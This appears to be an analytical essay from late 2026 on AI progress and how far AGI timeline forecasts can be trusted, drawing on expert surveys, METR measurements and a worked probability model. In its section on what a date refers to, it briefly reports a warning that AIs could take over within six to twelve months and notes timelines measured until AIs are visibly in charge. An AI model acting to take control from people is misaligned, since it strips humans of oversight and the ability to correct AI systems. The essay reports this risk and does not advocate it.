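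Results in mathematics suggest that AI can be original. Within three months, AI models helped to settle two of the most famous problems in the field. But a computer can check a proof, while it takes much longer to find out whether a research plan was worth following. By late 2026, AI was therefore most clearly weak at work where success is slow or difficult to measure. It is uncertain whether fixing this needs a new idea or just better training data.

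### Does AI resemble computer chips?

AI may not need a complete list of steps to keep improving. Chip makers kept to Moore's law for decades with inventions nobody had scheduled, and AI's progress may follow the same kind of trend. Reasoning models are a good test of whether it does.

Until 2024, AI companies improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. In September that year, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

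In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, which scored 37% on a difficult American mathematics exam, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a much smaller model trained to reason, scored 87%. A month earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning alone raised one of its models' scores on the same exam from 16% to 71%.

Nobody could have derived reasoning models from the scaling formula of 2020, but they built on earlier work. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and in 2022 researchers found that models did better if they wrote out their steps. AI researchers were in much the same position as the chip engineers of 2001 who needed a new insulating material.

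The trend continued through the change of method, as the comparison with chips would suggest, and even accelerated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen faster since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and that Fable 5.2 scored above even this faster trend. Spending has also sustained AI progress, as it did with chips. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023.

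However, AI's trend has a much shorter record than Moore's law and has been less steady. In Farmer and Lafond's model, once a forecast extends as far ahead as its data go back, uncertainty about the underlying rate adds as much error as future shocks do. METR's data go back seven years, but the faster rate goes back only about two or three. Anyone who extends the faster rate beyond 2029 is mostly guessing that it will last.

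Chips also show how such a trend could mislead people, since clock speeds stopped rising while transistors kept shrinking. AI could similarly keep getting better at tasks that a computer can check while improving much more slowly at the rest. The results from METR and Epoch are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with judgement improving at the same rate from a lower starting point. A few more rounds of both tests should help distinguish between these two explanations.

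### A blueprint for copying the brain

Whole brain emulation would produce machine intelligence by copying a human brain in software. Unlike AGI, it has had a written list of steps since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan them with microscopes. Software would trace every neuron and connection, work out how each one behaves, and run the whole network on a computer, connected to a simulated body.

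Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take at several levels of detail, then extrapolated computer prices to find when $1 million would buy enough.

| Detail of the simulation | Calculations per second | Date for a $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of simple neurons that fire in pulses | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
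| Chemistry of each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 |

They thought human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if the second level was detailed enough. That date hasn't passed, but the first date in the table was too early. In 2022 Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, became the first to officially reach 10^18 calculations per second.

Others were more optimistic. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. He later helped found the Human Brain Project, which cost about €600 million, and the European Union paid for most of it. The project ended in 2023 having produced brain maps and software but no simulated human brain.

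Brain scanning has advanced enough that in October 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 600,000 times as many. Working out how neurons behave from a wiring diagram may be harder than scanning them. Biologists have had a nearly complete diagram for a small worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but almost 40 years later nobody had used it to reproduce all of the worm's behaviour. Wiring alone doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes as the worm learns.

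When the roadmap appeared, a forecaster who trusted detailed plans would have bet on brain emulation ahead of AI, which had no comparable plan and no language model that could hold a conversation. AI has since advanced much further. Money explains part of the difference, because AI companies could sell each improved model and spend the proceeds on the next one, whereas a partial brain emulation has no customers. One comparison, chosen when the result was already fairly clear, can't prove that detailed plans are useless for forecasting, but it suggests that they are a poor guide to speed unless people know how to do every step and somebody will pay for them all.

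The roadmap was still useful for showing what was missing. Readers in 2008 could see that emulation depended on inferring behaviour from structure, and could check progress on worms and flies before considering humans. AI has no comparable list of what is missing. Engineers know how to make models better at tasks that a computer can check, so AI has a known path to more of that ability. For continual learning and judgement, they have several promising methods but cannot calculate whether these will be enough. This puts AGI in about the same position as fusion after the Soviet tokamak results, except that AI researchers have much more money and can run an experiment in days.

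## How much confidence do AI timeline estimates deserve?

Forecasts of AGI published in 2026 run from next year to the middle of the century. The forecasters used different definitions, and some answered before the year's most striking results. But they would probably still disagree if they had all answered the same question on the same day.

### Current estimates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which would beat the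 best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They gave that a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028.

The experts on the LEAP panel expect AGI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, published that June, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The institute defined AGI as an AI system on sale to customers that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work.

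*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median date for machines that beat people at every task was 2047. More than 1,000 researchers answered a newer round in December 2024. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), they expected AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, but it did so 21 months after the survey.

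| Forecasters | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Late 2029 (around January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029, from Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates (August 2026) | Probably 2027, from everyone (November 2026) |
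| AI researchers | Every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI researchers | Every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| LEAP experts | AGI | – | 2050, if before 2100 (May 2026) |

All the revisions in the table move to earlier dates, though the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later during 2025. Sarma and colleagues found the same shift to earlier dates across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They report that the expected wait for some versions of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 50 years to five.

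LEAP's panel first estimated a date for AGI in the 2026 survey, so there is no earlier estimate to compare it with. But the panel had already estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### What the date 2050 leaves out

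LEAP's 2050 date for AGI is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians of separate questions may not be consistent with each other.

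The panel predicted whether most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from predicting whether AGI would exist. In 2025 a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the institute had reported another forecast of panellists' opinions as an ordinary probability, and the institute corrected its wording.

In one short-term forecast, the panel's median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. METR had already measured a little over three hours in May 2026. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. The median expert therefore seems either to have expected progress to slow sharply or not to have done the calculation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each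 of the panel's first three surveys.

Different definitions don't explain the gap between the LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts. The AI Futures Project's standard, beating the best experts at virtually everything, is harder to meet than LEAP's, which is beating the 90th percentile at 90% of tasks. Yet Lifland and colleagues gave the harder standard two or three times the probability by the end of 2027 that LEAP's experts gave the easier one by 2039. LEAP's definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires a company to sell the AI, not just build it. LEAP's experts also answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs, and might give earlier dates now.

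### One report and a large revision

The AI Futures Project based its November revision mainly on a report about one company. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of AI research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

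Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, they had published model forecasts in which the probability of so large a speed-up by November was below 4%, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive.

When a measurement contradicts a forecast that badly, either may be wrong. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller speed-up, its contribution would be about 1.3 times, not 1.7. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

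Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, such as extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research done by AI. Most gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since several of the methods depend on Anthropic's own figures or its staff's impressions.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) said that the forecasters had moved in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argued that people should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were describing how fast they were moving.

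### Should we discount the dates?

Some people think the record of AI forecasting is so bad that nobody should take any AGI date seriously. Every forecast of human-level AI that has come due was too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that tracks the loudest public predictions, had resolved five by September 2026, only one of them as correct. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

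A list of predictions with deadlines can't show when forecasters were too cautious, and the most prominent predictions are unlikely to be typical. A poor forecasting record is a good reason to give any particular date less weight. It would be a reason to expect AGI later only if forecasters were consistently too optimistic, and recently most of them have been too cautious.

By contrast, Benjamin Todd, who has written about AGI since before the latest acceleration, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and he himself had mostly underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 it was already 94%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but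 the companies passed $100 billion in July. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

If forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, I think that partly justifies moving their AGI dates earlier, but the surprises are concentrated in work that a computer can check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster admits that he underestimated progress. He had expected that, on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI could handle tasks four times as long as on METR's tests, but the figure was about 20 times. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, however, the length was only a half or a third of METR's figure. Underestimating AI fivefold on checkable tasks does not necessarily mean underestimating it by nearly as much on the rest of a job.

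Forecasters also risk correcting the same error twice. Todd writes that his early forecasts were too slow because he had settled halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. By the end of 2025 he had stopped doing this, and his forecasts became more accurate. If other forecasters have made the same correction, moving their dates even earlier would overshoot. A forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should move it now, and should then be as likely to move it later as earlier.

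A more cautious approach is to trust measured trends for a year or two and ignore anything beyond. This fits the record of benchmark forecasts fairly well, though trends can mislead even over that period, as the AI Futures Project found in less than three months. But governments can't always avoid longer forecasts. A ministry planning pensions or power stations for 2040 has to assume something about AI, and refusing to forecast means, in practice, assuming that little changes.

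People could instead widen their ranges in both directions. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, already ran from 2027 to 2195. A range this wide still has practical consequences. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it works only when superintelligence arrives in 2027, or only when it arrives later.

Wider ranges also make early arrival more likely, which people who stress their uncertainty often miss. Suppose a forecaster's median wait for AGI is ten years, with an 80% range of five to 20 years. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, there is about a 1% chance that AGI will arrive within three years. If the forecaster becomes less sure and widens the range to between two and a half and 40 years, keeping the same median, that chance rises to 13%, and the chance of waiting more than 30 years rises from 2% to 15%. Distrust of AGI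 forecasts is therefore a reason to take both very early and very late arrival more seriously.

### A calculation with a missing idea

Much of the disagreement about AGI is about whether current methods are enough. A simple calculation can show how much this matters. Suppose that if current methods suffice, there is a 65% chance of AGI within four years. If an idea is missing, assume a constant hazard of 5% a year, so the chance that someone finds it within four years is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 4), or 18%. Assume too that AGI follows as soon as someone has the idea. If *p* is the probability that current methods suffice, then

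chance of AGI within four years = *p* × 65% + (1 − *p*) × 18%

A forecaster who sets *p* to 0.6 gets 39% + 7%, or about 46%. The table shows the results for other assumptions, and all of these numbers are only illustrative.

| Yearly hazard if an idea is missing | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 41% | 59% |
| 5% | 32% | 46% | 60% |
| 20% | 58% | 61% | 64% |

Whether AGI needs a breakthrough matters for its date only if breakthroughs come slowly. If the hazard of a breakthrough is 5%, someone who doubts current methods and someone who trusts them differ by 28 percentage points, but at 20% they differ by only six. At 26%, they would give the same answer, because people would find a missing idea as quickly as engineers could finish without one.

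The middle answer also depends heavily on the 65% chance of finishing within four years with current methods. If that chance is 40% instead, the middle answer falls from 46% to 31%. If it is 90%, the middle answer rises to 61%, the same increase as when the hazard goes from 5% to 20%. So people who agree that current methods suffice can still disagree widely about the date.

A breakthrough may also need years of engineering before it produces AGI. If the engineering takes two years, the breakthrough has to come in the first two years of the four-year period. The middle answer is then 43% at a hazard of 5% and 52% at a hazard of 20%, a difference of nine points instead of 15.

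### When AI looks for the ideas

The hazard, meaning the chance that a needed idea is found in a given period, might rise from 5% to 20% because AI now helps with research. Past waiting times come from a period when only people looked for ideas, and AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 suggests that this period is over. No earlier technology gives us a base rate for research in which AI also looks for ideas.

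Computer chips may be the closest precedent for AI that helps improve AI. Engineers have used computers to design the next generation of chips for decades, yet the growth rate of components per chip did not keep rising. Better chips made engineers more productive, but people still had to decide what to try, and new factories took years to build. AI's progress could similarly be limited by what AI can't yet do, such as judging which experiments are worth running, or by the number of chips available to run them.

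If METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup applies to the search for ideas, a hazard of 5% becomes 8.5%, and the middle answer rises from 46% to about 51%. AI would have to speed up the search fourfold for the hazard to reach 20%. The estimate is only a rough guide, because METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, and nobody has shown that missing ideas arrive faster in the same proportion.

But the hazard could also grow over time. If it starts at 5% and doubles every year, it reaches 40% in the fourth year, and the middle answer becomes 60%, about the same as with a steady 20%. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year. A forecaster who expects this kind of growth would get very different answers from small changes in its rate. If the hazard grew by half each year instead of doubling, the middle answer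 would be about 52%.

Another argument for a high hazard doesn't depend on AI's help. Deep learning began to outperform older methods of recognising images in 2012. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and reasoning models appeared in 2024. Three advances in 14 years gives a hazard of about 21% a year. That is probably too high, because it counts any major advance and identifies them in hindsight, while AGI might need one particular idea that nobody is close to.

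AI researchers disagree about how much automating AI research will accelerate progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would gradually turn from an assistant into a developer of AI, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The company researchers could see more of the evidence, but they had also chosen to work at those companies and had more to gain from believing in explosive growth.

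### No agreed finish line

Unlike a rocket reaching orbit, the arrival of AGI would not be an event everyone could see, and a small change in the question can move the forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that different wording can shift researchers' estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's own account of its 2026 survey gives two versions of the standard: better work than the 90th percentile of professionals in the main text, and better work than the best human in a footnote.

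The State of AI Report does not define AGI. The last of the nine predictions it published in October 2026 for the following year is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), contrasts this with LEAP's written definition and asks what anyone will use to grade the prediction a year later. The report grades its other predictions quite strictly, counting one with several conditions as right only if it meets all of them. Of the predictions for the previous year, it graded two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

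A date can also refer to something other than AI's abilities. According to Mowshowitz, people use "timeline" for the time until AI takes over AI research, until it changes the physical world, until people can no longer alter the outcome, or until AIs are visibly in charge. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in November 2026 that AIs could take over within six to 12 months. Because he was describing a risk, his warning can't be compared directly with LEAP's median date for AGI.

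### Slowing down, on purpose or not

AI progress could also slow for reasons unrelated to missing ideas. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project expected the computing power used for training and the number of researchers to grow more slowly than before, which it thought would slow progress unless automation made up the difference. New chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build, so a company that wants ten times as much electricity may not get it on time.

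Governments or companies might also slow AI down deliberately. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, or at least a much slower pace. If enough people believe their forecast, it may help bring about a slowdown that makes it wrong, whereas the chip industry's roadmap helped bring about the progress it predicted. So it matters that their forecast is conditional on nobody slowing AI down by much. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that cuts the probability of AGI within four years from 46% to 10%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 46% + 0.25 × 10%, or 37%. A forecaster could defend either 46% or 37%, but has to say whether the number assumes no major slowdown.

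### What a timeline should state

A useful timeline gives probabilities for several dates, including the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, because a median alone doesn't show whether the forecaster thinks next year is plausible. A group's median can be particularly misleading. If half of a panel expects AGI in 2030 and half in 2070, the median is 2050, which none of them expects. Combining the answers also requires judgement. In the surveys of AI researchers, each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to merge the curves.

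An AI timeline estimate should also include predictions that people can check before the final date. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction testable. The author thought it unlikely to come true, but gave the company some credit for making it and wished the company had said what should happen along the way. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with late dates should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

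The invented numbers from the calculation would make a reasonable timeline if written out in full. In December 2026, a forecaster gives a 46% chance that by December 2030 most LEAP panellists will agree that an AI system meets LEAP's main definition of AGI, if no government or company deliberately slows development. The chance is 37% when the possibility of a deliberate slowdown is included. The forecaster also gives a 60% chance that current methods are enough to reach AGI, and should lower that to 39% if nobody slows development and there is still no AGI by the end of 2030.
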